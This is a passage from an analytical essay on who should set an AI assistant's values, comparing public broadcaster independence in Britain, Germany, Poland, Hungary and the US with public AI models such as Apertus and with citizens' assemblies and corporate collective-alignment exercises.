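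The BBC must observe "due impartiality", a standard that the regulator Ofcom also applies to commercial broadcasters. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time. How much balance they need also depends on what the audience expects and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled what is coming. The BBC's own guidelines add that due impartiality doesn't require detachment from basic democratic principles such as the right to vote.

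In 2018, for example, the BBC's head of news told staff that they didn't need to balance climate scientists with people who deny climate change, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny a football result. A debate about how to cut emissions would still need several views.

An assistant could follow the same standard. It would set out the main positions if asked whether the country should build more nuclear power stations, but simply say yes if asked whether nuclear power emits less carbon than coal. Somebody still has to decide which questions are settled, and people who reject the answer will call that decision biased.

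### The review of the BBC's charter

The BBC will legally cease to exist if the government doesn't replace its charter by the end of 2027. This gives whichever party is in office at renewal power over it. The campaign group Media Reform Coalition (2026) wants to end all ministerial appointments to the BBC's board. It points out that only 43% of the 872,000 people who answered a BBC survey thought the BBC was effective at being independent of government. People chose whether to take part, so the figure is a poor guide to national opinion.

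On 16 March 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, announced plans for a permanent charter. That would remove the deadline, but the Media Reform Coalition objects in *A permanent Charter is not enough* that the government would keep its other means of control.

Nandy defended the present division of power in July, telling the Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that giving ministers no role in choosing the director general helps to prevent political interference. She said the government had, for a similar reason, ruled out funding the BBC from general taxation. She had also publicly criticised the BBC over several editorial failures, though she found this uncomfortable. Rupa Huq, an MP on the committee, complained that a party that governs for a long time can "stack" the BBC with its own people.

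In October the committee recommended an end to political appointments to the board, according to the UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026). The government plans to publish its firm proposals by the end of 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that ministers had made no decision on funding, according to Hibbs's *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"* (2026). By then, more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against making streaming subscribers pay the licence fee.

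### Germany's limit on politicians

Germany's constitution requires public broadcasters to be kept at a distance from the state. Its national television broadcaster, ZDF, operates under a treaty between the 16 German states. A large television council oversees programmes, and a smaller administrative council must approve senior appointments.

In 2009 ZDF's director general wanted to renew the contract of its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. The renewal needed nine of the administrative council's 14 votes. Opponents led by Roland Koch, the conservative premier of Hesse, blocked it. They cited falling ratings, but many people believed the real reason was Brender's refusal to give in to political pressure.

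Two states governed by Social Democrats, Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg, challenged the ZDF State Treaty. On 25 March 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled largely in their favour. It based the ruling on the constitutional freedom of broadcasting, which it interpreted as a duty to organise public broadcasters in a way that ensures diversity (*Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty successful*, 2014). The court's vice president said that broadcasters must not become "organs of the state", DW's *Court* (2014) reported.

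The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) set three conditions for a public broadcaster's supervisory bodies:

- People who belong to the state or are close to it may hold at most a third of the seats.
- The executive may not have a controlling influence over who fills the others.
- The law must bar people from those other seats if they are too close to the state themselves.

The cap matters because some appointments need a three-fifths majority on the administrative council. When state representatives held six of the 14 seats, they could block these appointments, which needed nine votes. On a council of 12 with four state members, the threshold is eight votes, which the other eight members can supply without any politician's agreement.

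The states had until June 2015 to rewrite the treaty. The Local's *Court* (2014) puts the old share of politicians and people close to government at 44%. Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* reports that the television council shrank from 77 members to 60 under the new rules. The court left politicians some seats because it wanted the councils to reflect many parts of society, including elected representatives. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he thought a third was still too many.

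### The European Media Freedom Act

EU law contains a weaker version of the same principle. Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires member states to ensure that public service media are editorially independent and offer a range of information and opinions impartially.

Governments must choose the heads of these organisations through an open procedure, for terms long enough to make them independent. A head may be dismissed early only in exceptional cases, on grounds set in advance, and a court must be able to review the dismissal. Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable. Each country must also have someone free of government influence check that it follows these rules.

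On 11 December 2025 the European Commission opened its first case under the Act, against Hungary. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2025) lists alleged breaches concerning public service media, state advertising and the independence of the media regulator. The case began with a formal letter and could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

Elsewhere, enforcement has barely started. The Brussels Times' *European Commission checking compliance with EU media freedom law* describes a Belgian regulator that could not investigate complaints about a minister's remarks on the public broadcaster RTBF because the authorities had not finished giving it that power. In March 2026 a Romanian media union asked the Commission to act against its government, a request the European Federation of Journalists backed in *Romania* (2026). Estonia's parliament has since required experts to make up a majority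 of its broadcaster's council, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-7* (2026).

### When election winners took control

In Poland, two opposing governments have replaced the public broadcaster's leadership after winning an election. Law and Justice, a nationalist conservative party, won a parliamentary majority in October 2015 with about 38% of the vote, and argued that voters had chosen change. Before the end of the year, parliament passed a law that ended the terms of the heads of TVP, the public television company, and Polish Radio. The law let the treasury minister choose their successors, and the minister appointed Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician, to run TVP.

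The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the 2015 law had wrongly shut the independent broadcasting council out of such appointments, but the government did not restore the council's role. International observers found that TVP acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election.

The opposition won in October 2023. Its leader, Donald Tusk, had promised to turn TVP back into public television within 24 hours. On 19 December, six days after the new government took office, the culture minister dismissed the boards of TVP, Polish Radio and the state news agency, and TVP's news channel went off air the next day. The minister relied on the state's rights as the companies' owner, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could have vetoed a new law. When Duda vetoed funding for the companies, the minister put them into liquidation,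 a legal status that let them keep broadcasting.

Tusk's government had better reasons to intervene than Law and Justice did, since TVP had been broadcasting propaganda. But the government's legal basis was arguably weaker, because Law and Justice had at least passed a statute. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw, which had criticised the old TVP, also questioned the takeover.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It created a Media Council whose members parliament elects by a two-thirds majority for nine years. Fidesz chose every member despite these apparent safeguards against political control, because it could reach two-thirds without the opposition's agreement, which such a vote normally requires. The nine-year terms outlast a government, so they then protected the party's choices.

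Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party in April 2026. The Slovak outlet HNonline's *Tisza predloží návrh na úplnú transformáciu verejnoprávnych médií v Maďarsku* (2026) reports that Magyar promised during the campaign to suspend public media news until it was balanced. Few governments can point to such a specific promise. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Мадяр реформує ЗМІ і ліквідує медійну імперію Орбана* (2026) reports that the bill that followed gave the governing parties and the opposition equal numbers of seats on a new supervisory committee, reserved places for independent journalists and required open competitions for senior jobs.

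Hungary's parliament passed the law on 23 June, and the existing managers' terms ended on 27 June (ta3, *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla*, 2026). In July the state channels had no news programmes. Orbán called this "despotic" and told people to follow private media close to his party (Јаковљевић, *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма*, 2026). By November, Pester Lloyd judged in *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) that the reform had established formal independence while centralising control, and reported plans to cut up to 160 jobs.

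The equal seats are an improvement on the system Fidesz built. But Magyar's party removed the whole management at once, as its opponents had done, and a later majority could cite the precedent. The new committee's independence will remain unproven until it broadcasts something that embarrasses the government.

The United States shows that a government can end a public broadcasting system without taking control of it. In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to local radio and television stations. The law barred federal officials from controlling what the stations broadcast and limited how many of the corporation's directors could come from one party. Congress usually approved the money two years in advance to discourage political bargaining.

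In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to stop funding NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias. In July, Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation for the next two years, by votes of 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. The corporation began to close the following month. NPR and PBS survived because they had other income, but many small rural stations depended heavily on the federal money.

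Congress was entitled to do this, since a legislature that can create a public service can abolish it. The motive is more troubling, because threatening to cut a broadcaster's funds over its reporting can influence that reporting without anyone giving an editorial order.

### Which protections lasted

Fixed and staggered terms gave little protection in these cases. They are meant to stop one government from replacing everyone at once, but a new majority can pass a law that ends all the terms on the same day. Advance funding also failed as a protection in the United States, because Congress could take back money it had already approved.

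The arm's-length arrangement worked better in Germany, where an independent commission calculates how much money public broadcasters need. In December 2020 the state of Saxony-Anhalt refused to approve an 86-cent rise in the monthly fee, which needed the consent of all 16 states. The Federal Constitutional Court put the rise into effect in 2021, holding that one state could not block it without a valid reason.

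Splitting board appointments between the government and others helps if the members the government doesn't control have enough votes to act without its support. The BBC's board can choose a director general whom ministers dislike, although the government still picks the chair. Hungary's Media Council shows that a high voting threshold alone isn't enough.

The best protection seems to be one that the current majority can't remove by itself. Germany's constitutional court enforced the rules and politicians obeyed, but Poland's government ignored its constitutional court's ruling. German parties may also have been less determined to take over public broadcasting, and a comparison of a handful of countries can't separate the effect of good rules from that of politicians' willingness to follow them.

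### American regulators after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 would make it harder to create an arm's-length regulator for AI in the United States. Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The law gave commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026).

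In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional. The decision expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that Congress had relied on when it set up other independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But in a separate case, the court did not let Trump dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

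Congress could still create an AI commission with expert members and fixed terms, but the president could probably dismiss any member over an unwelcome enforcement decision. The same is now true of the FTC, which would decide what counts as a distortion under its draft statement on AI accuracy.

A public body that built an AI assistant, but did not regulate anyone else's, might still be exempt from the president's removal power. The National Law Review quotes the court's observation that this power need not cover an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". No court has tested whether such a body would qualify, and it would still depend on Congress for money.

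### How assistants differ from broadcasts

A BBC news bulletin is public and the same for everyone who watches it. Viewers can complain, rivals can check it, and Ofcom can watch the recording. An AI assistant writes each answer for one person, who may be the only one who ever sees it, and the answer can depend on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the user's settings.

A regulator could put a standard set of questions to every large assistant and publish the results. That would catch a crude slant, but it would be less likely to catch one that appears only after a long conversation, or only for users whose histories suggest a certain political view. The regulator could learn more by reading real conversations, but then a state body would be reading people's private questions about politics, health and religion. Asking users to donate their chats would avoid this, though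 the donors might not be typical users.

Mistakes are also harder to correct with AI. A broadcaster can announce a correction in the next programme, but an AI company would have to work out which users had received a slanted answer.

Another difference is that companies own most assistants, while the public owns the BBC. Governments have traditionally justified rules for private broadcasters by pointing to the small number of available frequencies, but there is no similar limit on how many assistants can exist. On the other hand, an assistant's users can immediately question an answer or ask for the opposing case, which a television audience can't do.

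These differences weaken the case for an Ofcom for AI more than the case for a public assistant. A public body can publish its own model, instructions and test results without inspecting anybody's conversations.

### Apertus, a public model in Switzerland

Switzerland already has such a model, Apertus, which two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released on 2 September 2025. Its funding came through the board that supervises the federal universities and research institutes, with contributions from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom (2025). Anyone may download or adapt the model and inspect its training data and code.

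The researchers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles to guide Apertus on controversial subjects. *Apertus (2025)*, the technical report, says the charter draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The team collected possible answers to controversial questions and used another AI model to score each from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter. They then trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring answers. The scoring model was Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the researchers relied on a foreign company's model to interpret the Swiss charter.

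The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and average agreement with the articles was 97.3%, excluding people who were neutral or unsure. Such high agreement is unsurprising, since few people object to an assistant that uses verified facts or treats users with courtesy. The survey didn't ask how Apertus should answer questions about immigration or Swiss neutrality in the Second World War, on which respondents would have disagreed more.

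Sanders and Schneier (2026), two advocates of public AI, write in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that the Swiss project Apertus is largely independent of the country's political institutions by design. Its scientists didn't want politicians to have a say in their decisions. Sanders and Schneier see a drawback in this, because citizens have less control over Apertus than they might expect over a public water company. The team plans to open the charter to wider participation, but so far a small group of researchers has chosen the model's values, much as staff do at AI companies.

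Apertus is also far less capable than the leading commercial assistants. Sanders and Schneier compared the first version with the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, handles images and audio. The supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents. One of the project's leaders says Apertus is not meant to compete with the most advanced private models.

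That limits what Apertus can do for the public. The BBC can set a standard for British news because 94% of adults use it each month. A public assistant that few people use would mostly serve governments, researchers and newsrooms, and would leave the large companies' defaults as influential as before. Spending more might help, but Singapore's experience suggests that independence is difficult. Developers initially trained its public model, SEA-LION, from scratch, but recent versions are largely adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba.

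### What a patriotic remit could contain

Supporters of arm's-length bodies would reject the "patriotic AI" law because it lets the government decide how assistants describe the past. Having an independent regulator enforce it wouldn't solve this problem, because if the law required favourable descriptions, the regulator would still be enforcing the winning party's opinion.

The government could instead found a public assistant and ask it to help people understand the nation's history. A remit can be mildly patriotic without dictating conclusions. One of the BBC's purposes is to reflect the United Kingdom, its culture and values to the world, but the broadcaster must still report the country's failures. Under a similar remit, historians on the assistant's staff would decide how to present the expulsions, and ministers could criticize the result publicly but not change it.

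The governing party's 52% would entitle it to create this body and persuade parliament to fund it, but not to fill the board with its supporters. Sharing the appointments with the opposition is also in the party's own interest, because if 3% of voters switch sides, its rival will win the next election and inherit whatever powers over the assistant the law gives to ministers.

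## The case for citizens' assemblies and other direct public input

An arm's-length board can keep ministers from controlling an AI assistant's values, but its members are still a small group of appointees. Supporters of citizens' assemblies would have ordinary residents vote on those values after studying the question and discussing it with people unlike themselves.

A general election is a poor guide to voters' views on any one policy, but a citizens' assembly can spend several days on a single question, such as how AI assistants should describe the nation's past. Its members also have more reason than voters to learn about the subject, because one member in 40 is much more likely to change a recommendation than one voter among millions is to change an election.

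The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that a varied group can make better decisions than a group of similar experts, because its members are less likely to overlook the same things. Assembly members also have no campaign to pay for. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the organisation DemNext, said on the podcast Denizen that members think more about the public good because they can't be re-elected.

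### How an assembly works

Organisers usually choose an assembly's members through two lotteries. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how they invite a random sample of the population and then draw the members from the people who volunteer. Organisers used this method for an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The assembly's main organiser was the AI Center at EPFL, one of the two universities behind Apertus.

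The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. In response, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them offered to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political outlook.

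This adjustment can correct only some of the bias. About one in 40 of the people invited volunteered. People who placed themselves clearly on the right made up 11.2% of those who answered the question about politics, but 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the members. Organisers also can't adjust for traits they didn't ask about, such as confidence in front of strangers.

The members spent much of the first weekend on briefings. A professor from the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology.

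Facilitators then helped the members deliberate in small groups, under rules they had agreed on, such as sharing speaking time fairly. Their ideas fell into eight clusters, which they narrowed to five issues on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals, with changes to the wording shown on a large screen, debated them together and voted where they had to choose. The assembly approved 20 proposals.

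A deliberative poll has briefings and discussions like an assembly's, but it measures how opinions change when people learn more instead of producing joint recommendations. Participants answer the same survey before and after the event, and organisers usually compare them with a control group that did not attend.

Forty people can offer a wide range of views, but they are too few to settle a close question. If 52% of a country supports a policy, a random group of 40 has a 34% chance of containing more opponents than supporters, even before anyone changes their mind. A random group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Assemblies therefore tend to look for broad agreement. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

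### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles slightly and trained a research model on the result. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's. The research model performed at least as well as the standard one. Caputo takes this as a sign that alignment could become more democratic.

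That result shows that public input need not make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the public can settle contested questions, because the method filtered them out. Participants disagreed, for example, about whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. Anthropic kept only principles with support across opinion groups, so it included neither view in the constitution.

Meta's forum in October 2023 was larger and included real discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users. The proposals covered which perspectives a chatbot should draw on, whether it may discuss topics some people find offensive, and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. Participants met by video in small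 groups, and software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had not spoken. Another 1,108 people formed the control group.

In all four countries, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose over the weekend. It went from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. People who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious than those who had, particularly about offensive answers, but the two groups' views usually moved closer together.

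These changes suit a company that wants people to use its AI. An outside committee checked the briefings, and a control group helps rule out other explanations, such as that week's news. But a control group can only show that the event changed people's minds, not whether it presented the issues fairly.

OpenAI surveyed people without having them discuss the questions. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing answers in pairs, random rankings would have agreed half the time, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

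The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes to the Spec, which it reviewed internally. According to a summary by the website LLMBase, one adopted change clarified what political discussion the Spec allows. OpenAI declined to permit more tailored political content, despite considerable support for it, because of the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals. It deferred a decision on erotica for adults.

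OpenAI's caution about political targeting is reasonable, because participants judged single answers without considering what would happen if millions of people received them. An assembly could have discussed that risk. OpenAI also concedes that it never asked participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant.

In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, supported a deliberative poll on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. Participants favoured using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks, and were more willing to trust them with medical or financial tasks if users had to give final approval. They also wanted agents to suit local culture, but preferred that agents ask users what they want rather than infer it from location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's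 *People Shaping AI* lists academics and civil society groups that checked the participants' briefings for balance.

### Two exercises that universities organised

The Swiss assembly mostly discussed public policy. Its members asked for a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans and more help for people who lose their jobs to AI. They wanted national policy to respect human rights and Swiss values such as neutrality and democracy, but they didn't discuss how an assistant should apply those values to a disputed subject.

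In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as the legal duties of companies that build or use it. The poll is therefore evidence that the public can deliberate on AI regulation, but it doesn't show whether they can do the same for what a chatbot should say.

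### How much power did participants have?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for measuring how much power a company or government has handed over. They call its steps the Democracy Levels:

- Level 0: the company or government decides alone.
- Level 1: it asks the public a question of its choosing and interprets the answer as it likes.
- Level 2: the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance.
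- Level 3: the rule is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically under set conditions, such as the release of a new model.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. None of the other exercises ranks higher by the same test.

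| Exercise | Participants | Effect | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Shaped a research model; one clause later helped train a released model | 1 |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 | Advice to Meta | 1 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | OpenAI adopted some changes to its Spec and rejected or deferred others | 1 |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Advice to six companies | 1 |
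| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | Advice to politicians and society | 1 at most |
| Poll on Colorado's law, 2025 | 254 | Advice on regulation | 1 at most |

The last two might belong at level 0, because universities organised them and no government had asked for the results.

Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. It could have reached level 3 by making a binding promise to adopt them. But a higher level isn't always better, since a company could bind itself to a decision made by poorly informed people. Meta's Oversight Board is at level 4 because it makes binding rulings on individual posts, but its membership wasn't designed to represent the public.

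Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when it affects third parties, when people can't easily opt out, and when the stakes justify the cost. By these criteria, an assistant's default is a borderline case. Users can often change it with one request, but they can't avoid living among people who never change it.

### Combining votes on principles

Even an assembly with real power would need a rule for combining its members' views. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, compares such rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it throughout the development of AI, with collective input on whether to build a system, what data to train it on, how to label the data and what goals to train it towards. Technical choices such as the model's architecture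 are often too specialised for the public to make directly, but people may still care how those choices affect bias or energy use.

Different rules can produce very different constitutions from the same votes. Suppose 100 people must choose five principles from a list of ten. Sixty approve the first five, and the other 40 approve the last five.

| Rule | Principles the 60 want | Principles the 40 want |
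|---|---|---|
| Choose the principles with the most votes | 5 | 0 |
| Share the places in proportion to support | 3 | 2 |
| Require a majority in each group | 0 | 0 |

Counting votes alone would leave the smaller group with nothing. Anthropic's method in 2023 resembled the rule in the bottom row, which explains why the result was uncontroversial. Sharing the places would protect a persistent minority, but it could also give a model contradictory instructions, such as to praise the nation's founders and to dwell on their crimes. Sharing works better when the groups care about different subjects.

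### Letting AI agents speak for people

Most people will never sit in an assembly, so some researchers are testing whether AI agents could represent them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. They joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them after an interview, or gave their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

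The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which agents represented simulated people, and measured how close each group's final budget came to each person's wishes. They scored this by adding up the differences across the four priorities, halving the total and subtracting it from 100. For example, someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got four equal shares would score 80. People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative.

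A system like this could therefore favour people who know how to instruct an agent. It could also hide disagreement. When the agents wrote policies in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget, they agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion. This is a serious weakness in a method for settling questions on which people differ. For now, agents seem more useful for collecting opinions than for making decisions.

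### A public constitution for every model

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes going much further than any company has. The public in each jurisdiction would write a constitution, and developers would have to use it in training every leading model that operates there, including private ones.

Abiri wants AI systems to be legitimate, meaning that the public believes they exercise power rightfully. He identifies two obstacles. The first is opacity, because outsiders can't follow how a model reaches an answer. Publishing a company's constitution helps by showing the general principles, but it can't explain individual answers. The second is the lack of a political community. Anthropic writes its principles for humanity at large, so no self-governing people can regard them as its own.

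Under Abiri's plan, many people would take part at the beginning and end of the process, and a smaller group would do the detailed work in between:

1. The government educates the public about the issues.
2. Citizens contribute views through hearings, assemblies and online consultations.
3. A smaller body, with help from experts, deliberates and drafts the text.
4. The public ratifies it.

AI courts would then decide how the principles apply to particular cases, and developers would use these rulings in training.

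Abiri calls the plan a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will greatly change who holds power, and that training a model on written principles works as developers claim. It also has a political weakness, because if 52% of voters ratified a favourable account of national history for every large model, the other 48% would be no better off than under the "patriotic AI" law. Abiri's procedure is therefore easier to defend for floor rules and broad principles than for viewpoint rules.

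### Did anyone authorise the people in the room?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide for everyone else. An assembly may match the population when it meets, but its members then hear evidence that other citizens haven't heard, and some change their minds. The rest of the public never authorised these members and can't remove them. Lafont argues that asking the public to accept the assembly's conclusions means asking for blind deference.

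Spanish participants in Meta's forum viewed AI more favourably after the discussions than before. Their earlier opinion is a better guide to what Spaniards thought, since the later one is an estimate of what other Spaniards might have thought if they had attended the same weekend, and almost none did. Lafont would still let assemblies advise the public or challenge a prevailing opinion, as long as other citizens remain free to disagree.

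Landemore answered this kind of objection in *Open Democracy* (2020). Citizens can authorise the lottery itself, by law or referendum, instead of each representative, much as they accept juries whose members they did not choose. An assembly can also publish its reasons. Voters can't remove its members, but the members serve only briefly and then live under the rules they proposed.

This is a good defence of an assembly that a legislature or the voters created, but a weaker defence of the AI exercises, which companies and universities organised without asking permission.

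Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a worldwide process for writing AI principles. Companies would first use their AI assistants to question hundreds of millions of people. Citizens would then test the resulting draft in online discussions, and local, national and global assemblies could later approve or replace it. Landemore admits that a draft based only on assistants' users would have limited legitimacy, but points out that many constitutions excluded women at first and improved later. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because women had to live under those constitutions for generations before they gained a say.

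### Ireland's referendums

Ireland answers Lafont in practice by letting an assembly recommend a change and then asking everyone to vote on it. A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider several subjects, including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends on abortion, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing it for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban.

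Irish voters don't always follow the assemblies' recommendations. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care, with about 68% and 74% voting no, although an assembly of 99 citizens had recommended changes in both areas. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so it is hard to tell which version voters would have preferred.

A referendum deals with Lafont's complaint about authorisation, but it also brings back majority rule, so a persistent minority can lose a referendum as easily as an election. Countries also can't hold a referendum every time a company revises its model specification. Voters could more realistically approve a short list of principles and leave the details to a body that reports to them.

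### Who sets the question, and who has to listen?

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its conclusions by choosing its questions and participants. OpenAI chose the prompts in its survey, and Meta chose the countries for its forum. A government could ask how assistants should promote national pride without asking whether they should. The Swiss organisers let members choose their own issues, which made it harder to steer the outcome.

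Their briefings are easier to criticise. A professor at the EPFL AI Center gave a talk that covered Swiss AI projects, and the assembly later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL and Apertus as examples. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well have reached the same view without the talk. But people new to a subject find it hard to notice what a briefing leaves out. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting opponents choose some of the speakers. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) call for a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

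Sponsors can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. At their last meeting in 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. An essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, warns that online participation can engage people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to it.

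AI companies have a similar record. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, says the programme funded ten prototypes but never grew to match the company's reach. Anthropic's 2026 constitution came mainly from a small internal team, even though an AI interviewer had questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week the year before. OpenAI says in its later account of the Model Spec that it is still investing in collective alignment.

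Governments can give public input more weight than companies have given it. Tang describes how Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers in 2024 to ask what to do about scam advertisements, many of which used AI-generated fakes. The organisers then chose 447 people who were representative of the population and put them at tables of ten, where each person had to persuade the other nine before an idea could go further. Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that summer with new duties for advertising platforms. The citizens advised officials who could act and would answer for the outcome at the next election.

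A government or company could promise to reply to every recommendation by a set date and explain each refusal. It would still make the final decision, but ignoring the public would be more embarrassing. A veto procedure fixed in advance, as level 2 requires, would be stronger, because the sponsor couldn't invent a reason after seeing the result.

### What an assembly should leave to others

Some decisions about AI are unsuitable for an assembly even if its members are well informed. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that an assembly is well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It should not diagnose a technical failure, because that requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. It should not choose the response to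 an emergency either, but it can set limits in advance on what officials may do.

This division works quite well for assistants. An assembly could decide that assistants should present several accounts of a disputed event by default. If a model began insulting one ethnic group, engineers would need to find and fix the cause that day, and an assembly could later examine whether the company had responded well. In this argument, Xiyue doesn't say who should settle disputed facts. Citizens can decide how much space an assistant gives to national achievements, but a vote can't establish how many people the state expelled.

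### An assembly on "patriotic AI"

Supporters of assemblies would tell the winning party in the invented case that its 52% entitles it only to raise the question of how assistants should describe the nation's history by default. The government should put that question to an assembly and let the members consider having no rule at all. Historians who disagree with one another should brief them.

The organisers would have to take particular care over the families whose grandparents the state expelled. If these families make up 2% of the population, a random group of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them. With 150 members the chance falls to 5%, but the group would include only about three people from these families on average, and they could still find it hard to speak up. The organisers could reserve extra seats for them or invite them to give evidence.

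The assembly might well recommend something different from the law. Participants in the 2025 forum on agents wanted agents to ask users about their cultural preferences instead of guessing, and a similar group might prefer an assistant that asks users which account of history they want. If the assembly's members supported the favourable default by a wide margin and voters then approved it in a referendum, it would have a much stronger claim to public approval than the election gave it. The expelled families would still have good grounds to object, because a majority would still have outvoted them, even if it was better informed.

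## What an election result can authorise

The party behind the "patriotic AI" law won 52% of the vote on a manifesto that also covered tax, hospitals and other issues. It would say that those voters chose the law. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such a result also authorises any single policy in a winning party's manifesto.

### Dahl's four steps

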